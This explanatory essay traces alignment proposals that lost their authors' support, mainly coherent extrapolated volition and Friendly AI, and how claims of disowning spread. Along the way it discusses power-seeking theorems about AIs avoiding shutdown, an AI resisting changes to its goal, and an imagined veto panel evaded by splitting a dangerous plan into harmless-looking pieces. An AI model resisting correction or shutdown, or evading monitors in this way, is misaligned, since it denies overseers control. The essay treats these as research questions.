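# Alignment proposals that outlived their authors' support

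## What it means for an author to abandon a proposal

Alignment is the work of getting an AI system to pursue what its designers or users intend, or what is good for people. An alignment proposal is all or part of a plan for doing that, such as a training method or a rule about what kind of system to build. Some of the field's best-known contributions are instead theorems about how AI systems would tend to behave, or lists of problems worth working on, but researchers adopt and drop these in much the same way.

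Several well-known proposals have lost their authors' support, or people say they have, yet others still cite, teach and attack them. Two come from Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the field's founders. Coherent extrapolated volition, from 2004, proposes that an AI act on what humanity would want if it knew more and thought better, where those wishes agree. Friendly AI is Yudkowsky's name for a superintelligent AI (one far more capable than people) designed from the start to be good for humans, and for the project of designing it. Tool AI answers questions or computes options for a person to act on, and does not act by itself. The power-seeking theorems, by Alex Turner and co-authors, show that for most numerical rewards an AI could maximize, the best strategy keeps options open and avoids shutdown. In Paul Christiano's iterated amplification, a person helped by many copies of a model trains the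 next, stronger model. The last case comes from interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks, and covers a list of open problems and the method that overtook it, the sparse autoencoder. This is a small network that breaks a language model's internal activity into many rarely active and hopefully meaningful features.

Whether anyone should mind that these ideas survive depends on what their authors actually did, and "abandoned" covers a lot of different things.

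### Where proposals appear

Much alignment research first appears on web forums. Yudkowsky founded LessWrong in 2009 as a community blog about human reasoning. In 2018 the team that now runs it launched the Alignment Forum for alignment researchers, and according to the *LessWrong FAQ* (2019), everything posted there also appears automatically on LessWrong. In *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?* (2021), part of the Alignment Forum's FAQ, the team argued that immediate publication and ratings from many readers (their version of peer review) now offered the field more than journals could. They hoped the site would become "the archive and library of the field". By then several hundred researchers had contributed about two thousand posts.

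Authors can edit a LessWrong post after people have read it. The site keeps earlier versions behind a small icon next to the date, but an ordinary link leads to the current text, so a critic who quoted a post in 2014 may find that the sentence is no longer there.

A researcher or an institute can post a PDF on their own website without a publisher and later replace it with a better version, but they can't change the copies that other people have downloaded or that are stored on other servers. Books stay the same until a new edition. Conference and journal papers have a version of record, a fixed text that the publisher has formally declared published.

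Researchers post papers on preprint servers before or instead of publishing them in journals. On arXiv, the largest such server for physics, mathematics and computer science, an author can replace a paper, but every earlier version stays up permanently. According to arXiv's help page *Submission Version Availability*, readers can cite any version, and a link without a version number leads to the newest. Similarly, the biology server bioRxiv's *Preprint withdrawals* (2023) treats preprints as a permanent part of the scientific record and allows removal only in extraordinary circumstances.

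### Retraction, and why a forum post has no equivalent

Journals can formally take back an article by retracting it. The usual definition of retraction comes from the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), a British charity that advises editors. COPE's *Retraction guidelines* (2025) define it as a mechanism for correcting the literature and alerting readers to articles so seriously flawed that "their findings and conclusions cannot be relied upon". The flaw can come from honest error, a naive mistake or misconduct. COPE states explicitly that the purpose of retraction is not to punish the authors.

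Authors can request a retraction, as can readers, institutions or the editor, but under COPE's *Retraction Guidelines* (2019) the editor decides, and may retract a paper even if all of its authors object. The current version keeps that rule, with an exception for editors who have a conflict of interest. When a publisher asked whose name should go on a retraction notice, a few members of COPE's council advised using the journal's. They pointed out that the publisher issues the retraction even when the authors request it, and that the authors would not normally write the notice.

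*Communication of Retractions, Removals, and Expressions of Concern (CREC)* (2024), from the National Information Standards Organization (NISO), an American standards body, sets out how to label an article after the decision to retract it. The publisher puts "RETRACTED:" in front of the title, stamps a watermark on the PDF, adds the date of retraction to the first page, and links the article and the retraction notice to each other. The article normally stays online, since people may already have read and cited it. The publisher then sends the new status in machine-readable form to the databases and archives that hold the article, so that readers who find it through a search also see the warning. In September 2023, Crossref (2023), the nonprofit that registers identifiers for scholarly publications, announced that it had acquired the Retraction Watch blog's database of tens of thousands of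 retracted papers and opened it to the public.

The retraction system works less well in practice than this suggests. NISO's recommendations are voluntary. COPE's chair, Nancy Chescheir, complained in Retraction Watch's *New COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and more* (2025) that some notices give readers little information beyond the fact of retraction. Researchers also continue to cite retracted papers.

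Forum posts have no formal retraction process. No editor endorsed the argument, so nobody is responsible for withdrawing that endorsement. The *LessWrong FAQ* lists many moderator powers, including deleting comments, locking threads, banning users and moving a post back into its author's drafts, but not ruling that a post's argument has failed. The closest thing to retraction is a button that strikes through a comment to show that its writer no longer endorses it. An author who changes their mind about a whole post can edit it, write a new one, or mention the change in a comment. The most useful option is to attach a dated note to the old post, referred to here as an author's notice, explaining that the post is wrong, irrelevant or out of date. These notices are optional, and no database passes them on to people who have cited the post.

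The problem is worse for a self-published PDF, because it has no comment section. Comments help a little. The Alignment Forum's page for newcomers recommends four introductory series, including Christiano's *Iterated Amplification*. Readers have replied that the list is out of date, and one objected that it had nothing on interpretability, but these replies are below the list, where newcomers may not see them.

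arXiv does let authors formally withdraw a paper. Under the rules in *Withdrawing an article*, a withdrawal adds a new version with no text to download, only a public statement of the reason. The earlier versions remain readable, under a banner warning that the current version has been withdrawn. So an author who posts on arXiv can do by themselves a fair part of what a journal editor does.

Alignment forums need more than a retraction procedure, because retraction is the wrong tool for most changes of mind, even in fields that have it. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) writes in *Corrections and Version Control*, "Matters of debate and evolving science and methods are not errors." It advises handling them through letters, online discussion or new publications. A medical researcher who no longer believes in their old approach therefore has to write something new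 and hope people read it, much as an alignment researcher does. A paper whose author thinks it correct but beside the point would not meet any of COPE's grounds for retraction, since its findings are reliable.

Withdrawals from arXiv are consistent with this. In *WithdrarXiv*, Rao, Young and colleagues (2024) collected all the papers withdrawn up to September 2024, more than 14,000, and sorted the authors' stated reasons into ten categories. They derived the categories from the comments by grouping similar ones into a hundred clusters and reading through the clusters by hand, then had a language model assign each comment to a category. Critical errors accounted for 6,018 withdrawals (about 40%), incomplete work for 3,143, and absorption into a later publication for 2,843. No category covers work that is sound but no longer matters. The closest example, filed under incomplete work, is a physics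 paper whose author withdrew it because the approach covered only a restricted case and did not generalize easily. Withdrawal is also rare in machine learning, where many alignment papers are posted, at 1.3% of papers against 8.0% in differential geometry. That could mean that machine learning papers contain fewer fatal errors, but a false proof is also a much clearer reason to withdraw than a disappointing research direction.

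### Five kinds of disowning

An author disowns a proposal, in the plain sense, when they say publicly that they support it less than they used to. Such statements differ a lot in what a reader should conclude from them, and some so-called disownings involve hardly any statement. To illustrate the differences, suppose that in 2015 a researcher called Hobbs proposes the veto panel, in which a powerful AI may carry out a plan only if a hundred weaker AIs, each trained separately, all approve it.

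- Hobbs might decide that the proposal is *wrong*. In 2019 she adds a note to her post explaining that the powerful AI could cut one dangerous plan into twenty harmless-looking pieces and get each piece approved. The panel does not do what she said it would.
- She might decide that it is *correct but irrelevant*. Suppose the original post contained a theorem: if each panel member misses a dangerous plan with probability *p*, and their mistakes are independent, then all hundred miss it with probability *p*¹⁰⁰, which is tiny even when *p* is 0.9 (about 0.00003). Hobbs later writes that the theorem is fine, but that AIs trained on the same internet make the same mistakes, so it has no bearing on any system that anyone will build.
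- She might call it *out of date*. The panel suited AIs that produced a few written plans a day. Systems now take thousands of small actions an hour, someone has found a cheaper way of monitoring them, and Hobbs tells people to read that work instead.
- She might make a *quiet departure*. Her last post about panels is from 2017, and after that she publishes on other subjects. When a podcast host asks about the panel, she replies that she is mostly thinking about other things these days.
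- Or there might be only a *reported disowning*. In 2021 a critic writes that "even Hobbs has given up on the veto panel", without a link, and other people repeat it. The trail, if there is one, ends at a comment in which Hobbs said that a hundred members was probably too many.

These categories can overlap. An author may call the same proposal wrong in one place and out of date in another, and a quiet departure can easily become a reported disowning once other people describe it. The last two count as abandonment only in a loose sense, since an author who departs quietly says very little, and one who is reported to have disowned a proposal may never have done so. They are on the list because readers treat them as disownings.

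### What to ask of each case

The first things to establish about a real proposal are exactly what its author said, when, and where. The wording shows how much the author gave up. Hobbs might drop the number a hundred, the name, or her own plan to build a panel, and still think panels are a good idea. The date shows who could have known, since a 2016 paper could not have taken a 2019 statement into account. The location affects how many people see the statement. A note at the top of the original post will reach most people who open it, while a remark deep in a comment thread will reach hardly anyone.

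People who later use the proposal may or may not mention that its author changed their mind, and how that change matters depends on what they use the proposal for. A historian who writes that Hobbs's post got people interested in having AIs check each other needs to get the dates right. An engineer building a panel needs to know about the trick of splitting up a plan, whoever discovered it. A critic who shows that panels cannot work, and concludes that alignment researchers are naive, may be completely right about panels and still be wrong about the researchers, if none of them has defended a panel in years.

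An author's abandoning an idea doesn't make it a mistake for others to keep using it. Authors are the best authority on what they believe, and usually on what they meant, but they have no special authority over whether the idea is true. A theorem remains proved even if the mathematician who proved it loses interest in it. Similarly, journal editors can retract a paper that its authors stand by, and can refuse authors' requests for retraction, because the decision depends on whether the findings hold up.

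That said, an author's change of mind is some evidence. Hobbs has probably thought about panels more than almost anyone, and she has a strong incentive to defend them, so her saying that they fail deserves weight. How much depends mostly on her reason. If it is the argument about splitting up plans, anyone can check it, and after that her authority adds very little. If she says only "I'm thinking about other things", that could mean that she found a fatal flaw or that she got a new job.

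The clearest errors are presenting an old proposal as what its author now thinks, and relying on it without answering an objection the author has published. A subtler one is stale framing, in which people keep posing a problem in terms they don't realize the author has given up. Someone who has read the author's reasons and disagrees with them is doing research. For example, an engineer who builds a veto panel today for a system that can only submit whole plans has a good reply to Hobbs, because the system has no way to split its plans. If the engineer built the same panel because an old textbook recommended it, they would have no reply and would be safe only by luck.

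## Coherent extrapolated volition and the claim that Yudkowsky disowned it

People have claimed for at least a decade that Yudkowsky gave up on coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) almost as soon as he published it. The claim goes back to a joke in the paper and is mostly false. Yudkowsky did later stop recommending CEV for its original purpose, but that is different from giving up on it.

### The 2004 proposal

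CEV is a proposal for what a superintelligent AI should do if its builders could make it do whatever they liked. Yudkowsky (2004) set it out in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* for the Singularity Institute, the nonprofit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He warned that the hard part of making AI safe was giving an AI any goal that doesn't wipe everyone out, rather than deciding what it should do. An AI that learned to make humans smile, for example, might cover the solar system with tiny smiley faces. Because people find it much more fun to argue about what a superintelligence should do than to work on the technical problem, he required anyone who wanted to speculate about CEV's decisions on SL4, a mailing list where he discussed AI, to donate to the institute. Ten dollars bought 48 hours of argument, and $1,000 bought unlimited argument until the Singularity.

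The proposal starts from the difference between what someone decides and what they want. Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses the diamond is in it, but it is in box B. His decision is box A, but his *volition*, in Yudkowsky's sense, is box B, because he would ask for box B if he knew the facts. Someone who knows where the diamond is and gives him box A anyway hasn't helped him.

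To *extrapolate* a volition is to work out what a person would want if they were better informed and had changed in ways they would approve of. Yudkowsky described humanity's extrapolated volition as what we would wish for if we "knew more, thought faster", had become more like the people we want to be, and had grown up further together. Knowing more covers the case of Fred's boxes. Thinking faster covers cases where another week of thought would show someone a better way to get what they want. Becoming more like the people we want to be covers desires that people would rather not have. If Fred wants to murder Steve out of hatred, but also hopes to become someone who hates nobody, his extrapolated volition doesn't include murdering Steve. Growing up together matters because people form their values by living with each other, so the AI shouldn't predict what each of us would become in isolation.

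Sometimes an extrapolation gives no clear answer. Yudkowsky used *spread* for unpredictable results and *muddle* for self-contradiction, as when someone wants a banana only until they get one. *Distance* measures how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now. Box B is a short distance away because Fred would agree to it at once. At a long distance, people would find their own extrapolated wishes incomprehensible.

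An AI running CEV would go through roughly these steps:

1. It models living people in enough detail to predict how their wishes would change under the four conditions.
2. It extrapolates all of them, including their influence on each other, and keeps track of spread, muddle and distance.
3. It looks for *coherence*, meaning wishes that many extrapolated people share and few strongly oppose.
4. It acts on those wishes and leaves everything else open.
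5. It asks what humanity would want to run in its place, which could be a better way of extrapolating, a constitution, or no AI at all, and replaces itself with that.

If people's wishes turn out to be too chaotic, the AI doesn't guess. It calls a programmer or shuts down.

Coherence depends on how strong and clear a wish is, as well as how many people share it, so a muddled preference among 60% of humanity could lose to a strong and clear one among 10%. It also takes less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Suppose our distant future selves would probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody alive can understand. Yudkowsky thought this would be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes we have.

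The final step matters most for the later dispute. Yudkowsky called CEV an "initial dynamic", a first process for finding out what solution people want. He distinguished this from the solution itself, which he called a Nice Place to Live. Such a place might, for instance, run on a small set of background rules that everyone can understand. He didn't want programmers to build in such rules at the start, since the rules are guesses and may be hard to remove.

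Yudkowsky opposed simply giving the AI a list of good moral principles. Human beings have hundreds of drives, he argued, and an AI with a list of ten would override everything the list left out. It might, for example, protect people from harm at the cost of their liberty. He also didn't trust anyone, himself included, to write the list. He imagined al-Qaeda programmers who were about to build a superintelligence and sincerely wanted to avoid a terrible mistake. Telling them to adopt his values would be as useless as their telling him to study the Qur'an. But each side could advise the other to extrapolate the wishes of everyone in the world, so he followed that advice himself.

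### Objections and replies

The philosopher Nick Bostrom discussed CEV at length in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. According to a March 2026 copy of Wikipedia's *Coherent extrapolated volition*, he saw several advantages in it. It leaves room for moral growth, and it limits how much a small group of programmers can decide, which gives people less reason to race to build superintelligence first. But he noted that it has "a number of free parameters", and different settings yield different proposals. For example, someone has to choose how far to extrapolate and how to weigh a strong wish against a common one.

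The 2004 paper has a partial answer to this. The first version of CEV needs only to be good enough to obtain a better one from people, so the final step can correct mistakes in the settings. Yudkowsky also limited the programmers' tuning to about three attempts at a definition, since three is the traditional number of wishes. He noted that this gives them 1.6 bits of influence over the future (log₂ 3, where one bit is a single yes-or-no choice). Even after one failure, they would have to rethink their whole strategy before trying again. He thought they should be extremely reluctant to look through sixteen definitions for one they liked, which would give them four bits. These limits help only if different reasonable starting points lead to similar outcomes. He conceded that they might not, and his response was "Whatever", as long as we end up in a Nice Place to Live. That seems too relaxed,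 because if two definitions lead to pleasant but very different futures, the programmers still pick the future by choosing between them.

The proposal also leaves open whose wishes count. Bostrom raised the cases of embryos, people with severe dementia and patients in a vegetative state, and worried that a process that consults only humans would be ungenerous to animals and digital minds. He considered adding a mechanism for letting more beings in later. Yudkowsky gave a similar reply in *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an article probably written around 2016 for Arbital, a website that explained mathematics and AI alignment. He proposed starting with all living humans, arguing that their extrapolated selves will include animals if people would want that after thinking it through. A mistaken decision by the programmers to include animals from the start, however, may be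 permanent. He added that "everyone alive" is a simple boundary that people with different moral views could agree on.

A commenter on the article disagreed that CEV would prevent conflict. The commenter argued that rich people might propose weighting everyone by their current influence, that traditionalists might want a vote for everyone who ever lived, and that none of these options is obvious enough to rule out the others. Equal weights would also greatly reduce the influence of the researchers, investors and regulators whose cooperation the project needs, the commenter pointed out. This is a good objection to the claim that CEV would prevent conflict, but a weaker one to the claim that it would be fair, since a fair arrangement may well leave investors with less influence than they have now.

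The most common objection to CEV is that people's values might never converge, however long they thought. This objection comes partly from the name. In a remark quoted in LessWrong's entry on CEV, Yudkowsky explained that "coherent" means the AI "should only act on the coherent parts", not that he predicts people will agree. For example, nearly everyone would want not to be turned into paperclips, so the AI would prevent that, but it would leave people to choose their own pizza toppings. He did expect a fair amount of agreement, partly because hatreds tend to cancel out. Israelis and Palestinians may hate each other, but Gandhi loves everyone, so wishes like his add up.

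If the AI found no agreement even about paperclips, then according to Arbital the programmers have probably picked a silly definition of extrapolation and should rethink it. The danger is that they will keep rethinking it until they get an answer they like. The article warns that if a team needed a dozen tries, the one that finally passed would probably be the first whose remaining flaws were all hidden.

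Agreement could also lead to a bad outcome. In 2004 Yudkowsky considered a world where only 20% of people care about being nice, and the other 80% might vote to let anyone with enough computing power create conscious beings and torture them. He called this "a real possibility" but refused to add a rule against it, because if he was going to tamper with CEV until it came out right, he might as well abandon it. The programmers could turn the AI off before the point of no return, or appoint a Last Judge, a person who looks at the predicted outcome and answers only yes or no, but they could not steer the AI toward a different outcome.

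The Arbital article has a more elaborate safeguard. The AI first extrapolates everyone, then extrapolates the project's contributors and lets their extrapolated selves accept or reject the whole result. If they reject it, the AI extrapolates everyone again, leaving out the parts of people that would ignore everybody else's wishes if they had unchecked power. The contributors vote on this version as well, and if they reject it too, the AI shuts down. The reasoning is that people who accept unilateral action can't complain when others unilaterally exclude them. Someone who considered CEV obsolete would be unlikely to work out a procedure this detailed.

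Thomas Cederborg found a different problem in 2023. The article uses Bostrom's parliamentary model to explain how a minority could protect something it cares about. In this model, delegates with different values bargain over what to do and can use their limited influence on whatever matters most to them. How they bargain depends on what happens if the talks fail, and in Bostrom's original version a random delegate then becomes dictator. Suppose that 1% of people would use that position to create a hell for everyone else, that all the others would create a heaven, and that hell is a hundred times as bad as heaven is good. For someone in the other 99%, the lottery is worth 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01, slightly worse than an empty future. The 1% can therefore demand control of everything in exchange for not building hell, and the others do better by giving in. In a signed addition to Arbital,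 Yudkowsky agreed that this was more than enough reason not to start from a random dictator.

### How a joke became a disowning

The 2004 paper has two jokes about going out of date. In the introduction, Yudkowsky wrote that the text was current as of May 2004 and shouldn't become "dreadfully obsolete" until late June, when he planned to have an unexpected insight. According to an update in brackets, it actually "took two days", but the text still "isn't too far from the mark".

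The other joke comes in the section on CEV as an initial dynamic. Yudkowsky admitted that he had confused CEV's purpose as a first process with its appeal as a Nice Place to Live when he first wrote the essay. "Yes! This essay is already obsolete!", he wrote, complaining that nothing he had written in three years was still current when he published it. His rules about coherence and influence would have made it too hard to reach the agreement needed to replace the programmers' first design, so he demoted them from requirements to features that a Nice Place to Live might have. He thought a sufficiently strong agreement should be able to rewrite the initial dynamic entirely. He explained that he had left the passage in to show that he was still working on these issues, and added that for all he knew he might scrap CEV in 2005.

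The obsolete part was in a draft, and the published version corrects it. Readers who missed the tone could easily get a different impression.

LessWrong's wiki entry *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* says that "Yudkowsky considered CEV obsolete almost immediately after its publication in 2004." The next sentence mentions the distinction between an initial dynamic and a Nice Place to Live, and adds that his paper was essentially conflating the two. Neither sentence has a citation, although the paper is in the entry's reading list. Almost everything in these claims can be found in the paper, but the entry treats the idea as obsolete rather than the paper, and presents a confusion that Yudkowsky caught before publication as a reason for giving up afterwards.

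The sentence was probably in the entry by March 2016, since LessWrong's list of revisions shows few edits between then and 2019, and those seem to have changed only the links at the bottom. On 22 August 2020 a user called Gyrodiot cut more than two thousand characters from the entry, apparently including the sentence. On 16 September another user, Ruby, restored the longer text, including the sentence. Later editors corrected typos such as "handling him the box". In December 2023 Yoav Ravid added 411 characters, about the length of Yudkowsky's signed explanation of the word "coherent". If that was the addition, the entry then contained both Yudkowsky's explanation of the idea and, a few paragraphs later, a sentence implying that he had considered it obsolete for nineteen years.

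From there the claim reached Wikipedia. The March 2026 copy of *Coherent extrapolated volition* has a section called "Yudkowsky's later view". Its only source is the LessWrong entry, retrieved on 17 May 2025, so an editor probably wrote the section around then. It begins much like the LessWrong sentence, saying that Yudkowsky described the concept as outdated almost immediately. The section calls this a later view, though it dates from the original 2004 paper. It then says he warned against conflating CEV with a practical strategy for AI alignment and emphasized that real alignment mechanisms must deal with greater complexity. LessWrong's entry contains no such warning. The 2004 paper does discuss a conflation, but between two purposes that CEV might serve. Yudkowsky had presented CEV as a description of his current plans in case he solved the harder technical problems, so he wasn't separating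 it from practical strategy.

Longterm Wiki's *Coherent extrapolated volition*, a catalogue page about the Wikipedia article, notes that the article carried a warning about text from a large language model. The warning doesn't identify which passages came from the model. Still, the section reads like something a language model might write if asked to expand on LessWrong's two sentences without consulting the paper.

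Both versions of the claim have since been removed. The sentence was gone from LessWrong's entry after its last edit, made on 17 April 2026 by Oliver Habryka, who leads the team that runs the site, and it was still absent on 27 November 2026. If the Wikipedia editor was reading the sentence in May 2025, someone removed it in the eleven months between, quite possibly Habryka in that edit. The Wikipedia section disappeared between March and 30 October 2026. By then the article also described CEV more accurately. The March text said the AI would combine everyone's preferences into a coherent utility function (a single numerical score for outcomes), while the newer text explains that the AI shouldn't decide questions on which humanity's will is still unpredictable.

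While the sentence was still up, it misled at least one well-informed person. A commenter on LessWrong wrote that any mention of CEV should note that its creator almost immediately disavowed it, and that nobody really defends it. Another user, baffled, replied that Yudkowsky had definitely not disavowed CEV and that many people would be happy to defend it, for example as a shared reference point for dividing the gains from AI fairly. This user guessed that the commenter had misread Yudkowsky's advice not to make CEV the first goal of a superintelligence.

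LessWrong had two entries on CEV with nearly the same name. One had the text of Yudkowsky's Arbital article, which defends the idea at length. The commenter had remembered the other, the old wiki entry with the unsourced sentence. They noticed the missing source, wrote that "disavowed" was probably the wrong term, and accepted the correction, but still thought that Yudkowsky disliked the name. One participant went back to the 2004 paper, quoted the start of the section on the initial dynamic, and couldn't see where the part about conflating two definitions came from. It comes from the next page of the same section, and the old entry's claim was a misreading of the paper rather than an invention.

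### What Yudkowsky said later

Yudkowsky later postponed CEV rather than disowning it. On Arbital, he called it the ideal thing to do with an autonomous superintelligence, provided that its builders are extremely confident they can align it with a very complicated goal. That condition rules out anyone building their first one. He recommended that the first advanced AI be a Task AGI, which carries out limited jobs for its operators. They would use it for some relatively simple act that removes the immediate danger of another team building an unsafe AI. Everyone could agree in advance to try CEV after that, perhaps with a second AI.

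Yudkowsky had several reasons for postponing CEV. An AI with an open-ended mission is harder to make safe than one that does a task and stops. CEV is also a strange goal because it refers to itself, and even a phrase like "know more" depends on unstated judgments about what matters. To interpret such phrases, the AI would first need to reliably understand what its programmers mean, which they would have to teach it because they couldn't write it down. All of this would have to work the first time. Yudkowsky thought such a plan made sense only if CEV turned out to be simpler than it looked and advanced AI was unusually far off. If advanced AI was twenty years away or less, he thought people should consider Task AGI.

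Yudkowsky defended CEV wholeheartedly, arguing that people who disagree about values could still agree on it, just as two physicists who disagree about the mass of the electron can agree to run an experiment. Neither physicist would let the other program their favourite number into an AI, and both would dislike splitting the difference. But they might accept an AI that weighs the evidence for itself, at least while neither knows the answer it will reach.

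By 2022 Yudkowsky had become much gloomier about AI in general, and CEV seemed to him even further out of reach. He considered it "much much more difficult" than "strawberry alignment", his name for getting an AI to make two strawberries that are identical down to the cellular level, and do nothing else, without destroying the world. He expected humanity to fail even at the strawberries, so he saw no room for "luxury targets like CEV" and had ruled it out for a first try at superintelligence. He thought that even a miracle big enough to save us on the easier problem wouldn't be enough to get CEV right on the first attempt.

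Yudkowsky went further in his 2023 reply to Cederborg, writing that anyone who couldn't reliably spot the random-dictator problem wasn't reliably smart enough to implement CEV. He included himself among those who might have missed it. He added that humans of ordinary intelligence probably shouldn't attempt CEV anyway, even with a long time to deliberate. In the original Arbital text, a project might turn to CEV with its second AI, but this reply seems to imply that the project would need smarter people first.

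In 2004 Yudkowsky planned to run CEV on the first superintelligence, if his side managed to build it. He has since clearly given up that plan, but not the idea that CEV describes what a superintelligence should ideally do. His position is closest to calling the proposal correct but irrelevant, at least for anyone working on the first such system. Critics who attack CEV as his plan for that system are therefore attacking a position he left years ago, but those who argue that humanity's extrapolated wishes would be a bad guide to the future are disputing a view he was still defending in 2023.

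### CEV in 2025 and 2026

CEV is still in use, though how much depends on how one counts. LessWrong lists eighteen posts from 2025 and the first four months of 2026 under its CEV entry, but only three scored more than forty points. One of these, from December 2025, is Roger Dearnaley's alternative to CEV, which bases an AI's learning of human values on evolutionary psychology. Academics cite the idea too. The first reference in Wikipedia's article on CEV, supporting its definition, is a June 2025 article by Saša Josifović in *AI and Ethics* on legal and administrative frameworks for aligning AI with human volition. The Wikipedia article also describes Krzysztof Sołoducha's variant, "Coherent, Extrapolated and Clustered Volition", which is meant to reflect the moral preferences of different cultural groups.

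Cederborg, at least, was careful to specify in the title of his 2023 post that it concerns the most recently published version of CEV, and Yudkowsky changed his article in response. In January 2025 Cederborg followed it with a much longer post about a problem that many alignment targets share. Critics who keep track of an author's current views are more likely to get an answer.

The liveliest recent debate involving CEV hardly depends on Yudkowsky's opinion of it. Oliver Habryka's *Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad* appeared on 18 April 2026, less than eight hours after his edit to the LessWrong entry. It argues that the future would probably be good if a superintelligence carried out a dictator's extrapolated wishes. Habryka reasons that dictators do many of their worst things to stay in power, and that a Putin who had everything he wanted, and unlimited time to learn and reflect,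 would no longer need to do them. Putin has friends and presumably wants them to do well. He might torture his enemies, but he would have to create enormous numbers of new victims to outweigh the good in a universe full of happy people, and few people want that. Habryka concludes that it's a mistake to rush to build AI before China does if rushing makes it more likely that nobody's values shape the future.

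The post doesn't mention Yudkowsky's later view and has little reason to, because Habryka wasn't proposing that anyone build a CEV machine soon. The commenters' objections were about people's motives. One thought that many people enjoy having power over others for its own sake, and might still endorse that enjoyment after long reflection. A selfish ruler might also not care about filling the universe with happy people, and might instead hoard its resources to extend his own life and keep a small court to terrorize. There could then be about as much terror as happiness. This commenter currently rated Putin getting advanced AI as worse than extinction, while Habryka was more than 90% confident that Putin would turn out fine. A reply post on 6 May, *Many individual CEVs are probably quite bad*, scored 110 points, against 72 for Habryka's.

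One of the commenters remembered that CEV was originally about humanity as a whole. Applying the term to a single person is common enough that LessWrong's entry mentions it, but this looser usage leaves out much of what was supposed to make CEV safe. In the 2004 version, everyone who would suffer from a cruel wish counts against it, and blocking something takes less agreement than doing it. These safeguards don't work when only one person's volition is extrapolated, because nobody else can object.

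## Friendly AI: the design project its institute gave up

CEV was part of the Singularity Institute's larger project to design and build a superintelligent AI that would be good for people. Yudkowsky founded the institute in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins. It became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013, and it now wants governments to stop anyone from building superintelligent AI. MIRI itself announced most of the steps in this change. Yudkowsky's opinion of the long text that laid out the original design is less clear.

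### The plan to build one

According to a strategy update MIRI published in January 2024, the institute's founders originally wanted to reach smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, because they assumed that a more intelligent mind would also be more moral. When Yudkowsky looked into this assumption, he decided he had been completely wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to making AI safe.

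A LessWrong reader later retold the argument that changed his mind. It imagines a superintelligence that maximizes whatever is valuable, then adds a gnome at the start of its decision procedure who changes "maximize" to "minimize". The new machine is just as intelligent as the old one, but it minimizes whatever is valuable. If both machines are possible, intelligence doesn't make a machine good, and someone has to design it to be good.

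In a video that was online by 2011, Yudkowsky explained that getting a Friendly AI requires someone to build one, and that "'Someone' is us." His own job was to work out how to build it and then do so.

In a comment on Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2008 post *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, a reader objected to his plan, summarizing it as finding an extremely robust solution to the Friendly AI problem and only then building a powerful AI. The reader thought that people working on Friendliness without a concrete AI design would probably miss important things, and expected that solving Friendliness would take longer than building the first powerful AI. MIRI eventually gave a version of the second objection as a reason for changing course.

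### What the 2001 design said

Yudkowsky's *"Friendly AI" appears at last!* (2001) announced a first draft of the design in April. He had intended it as a small part of another paper, but it took eight months to write and came out more than twice as long as the rest of that paper. Version 1.0 followed in June as *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001). According to MIRI's 2024 summary, the institute made safety its focus two years later, but the 2001 text already warns that failure could cost humanity its future. The shift towards safety was probably more gradual than the summary suggests.

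Yudkowsky defined Friendly AI as the production of actions that benefit humans and don't harm them, by AI systems advanced enough to make real-world plans. He included systems far beyond human level, so a design couldn't depend on the AI having limited intelligence or believing something false. A design that did would work for a while and then fail completely. He also thought it safest to assume that nobody could restrain such an AI by force, which leaves its goals as the main thing to work on.

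A good part of the text argues that people worry about the wrong goals. Resentment, selfishness and the urge to hit back come from human evolution, so an AI won't have them unless someone puts them in. If someone attacked a young AI, it might never think to retaliate. Yudkowsky worried more that the programmers would make mistakes, which he thought nearly certain. Most of the design is about how an AI could survive those mistakes.

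Yudkowsky began with a goal system that has one top-level goal, Friendliness. Everything else, including improving itself, is worth doing only because the AI predicts it will lead to Friendliness. At first the AI won't understand why some of these lesser goals matter, so the programmers tell it that they do. The AI treats their word as evidence until it can check for itself.

If an AI takes its current top goal to be correct by definition, any attempt to change that goal conflicts with it, and the AI has a reason to resist. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to treat its description of Friendliness as a hypothesis about something outside the AI, which it might have wrong. He called this *external reference semantics*.

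Suppose, with invented numbers, that a traffic-control AI is 80% sure that Friendliness means minimizing accidents however long people have to wait. Its programmers object, which they would do 90% of the time if the AI were wrong and 10% of the time if it were right. By Bayes' theorem, its confidence should fall to (0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9), or about 31%. The objection gives the AI useful information, so the AI has no reason to get around it.

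However, this only works while the AI is unsure. If it starts out 99.99% confident, the same objection lowers its confidence to about 99.9%, and it will probably carry on even if it has learned the wrong thing.

Yudkowsky proposed two further layers. With *shaper/anchor semantics*, the AI learns its programmers' moral beliefs and the reasons behind them, so it can notice when the programmers have misapplied their own principles. For instance, an AI that understood why its programmers value equality could notice when they had forgotten to apply it. *Causal validity semantics* is meant to let the AI find errors in the design itself, including in the idea of shapers and anchors. Yudkowsky imagined a later researcher writing a better book called *Creating Friendlier AI*. He thought a perfect Friendly AI would be smart enough to rebuild itself along the lines of that book.

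According to a summary on the Alignment Forum's wiki, *Creating Friendly AI* says that making an AI Friendly should take little programming effort compared with creating AI in the first place. Its policy chapter covers regulation, relinquishment (choosing not to develop the technology) and selective support. The table of contents marks the first two with a minus sign and the third with a plus.

### "A different person"

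On his website, Yudkowsky asks visitors to treat anything from 2001 or earlier as the work of "a different person who also happens to be named 'Eliezer Yudkowsky'". He adds, "I do not share his opinions." An earlier, harsher version of the page called most of his old writing "horrifically obsolete" and described 2002 and 2003 as "an iffy call".

The statement covers *Creating Friendly AI* only because it came out in June 2001. Yudkowsky doesn't name the text or say what is wrong with it, so readers can't tell whether he rejects external reference semantics, the policy chapter, or just the tone.

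The more specific claim is second-hand. In *CFAI doc in SIAI FAQ*, a LessWrong thread from around 2011, someone had found a link to the text in the institute's FAQ and asked whether it was worth reading. One person answered that Yudkowsky says no. Another mentioned his "insistence that it is obsolete" and agreed, but knew people at the institute who thought it made important points that appeared nowhere else. A third said that CEV had largely replaced it. These reports are consistent with the notice on his website, so they are much more believable than the story about CEV, but they don't include his reasons either.

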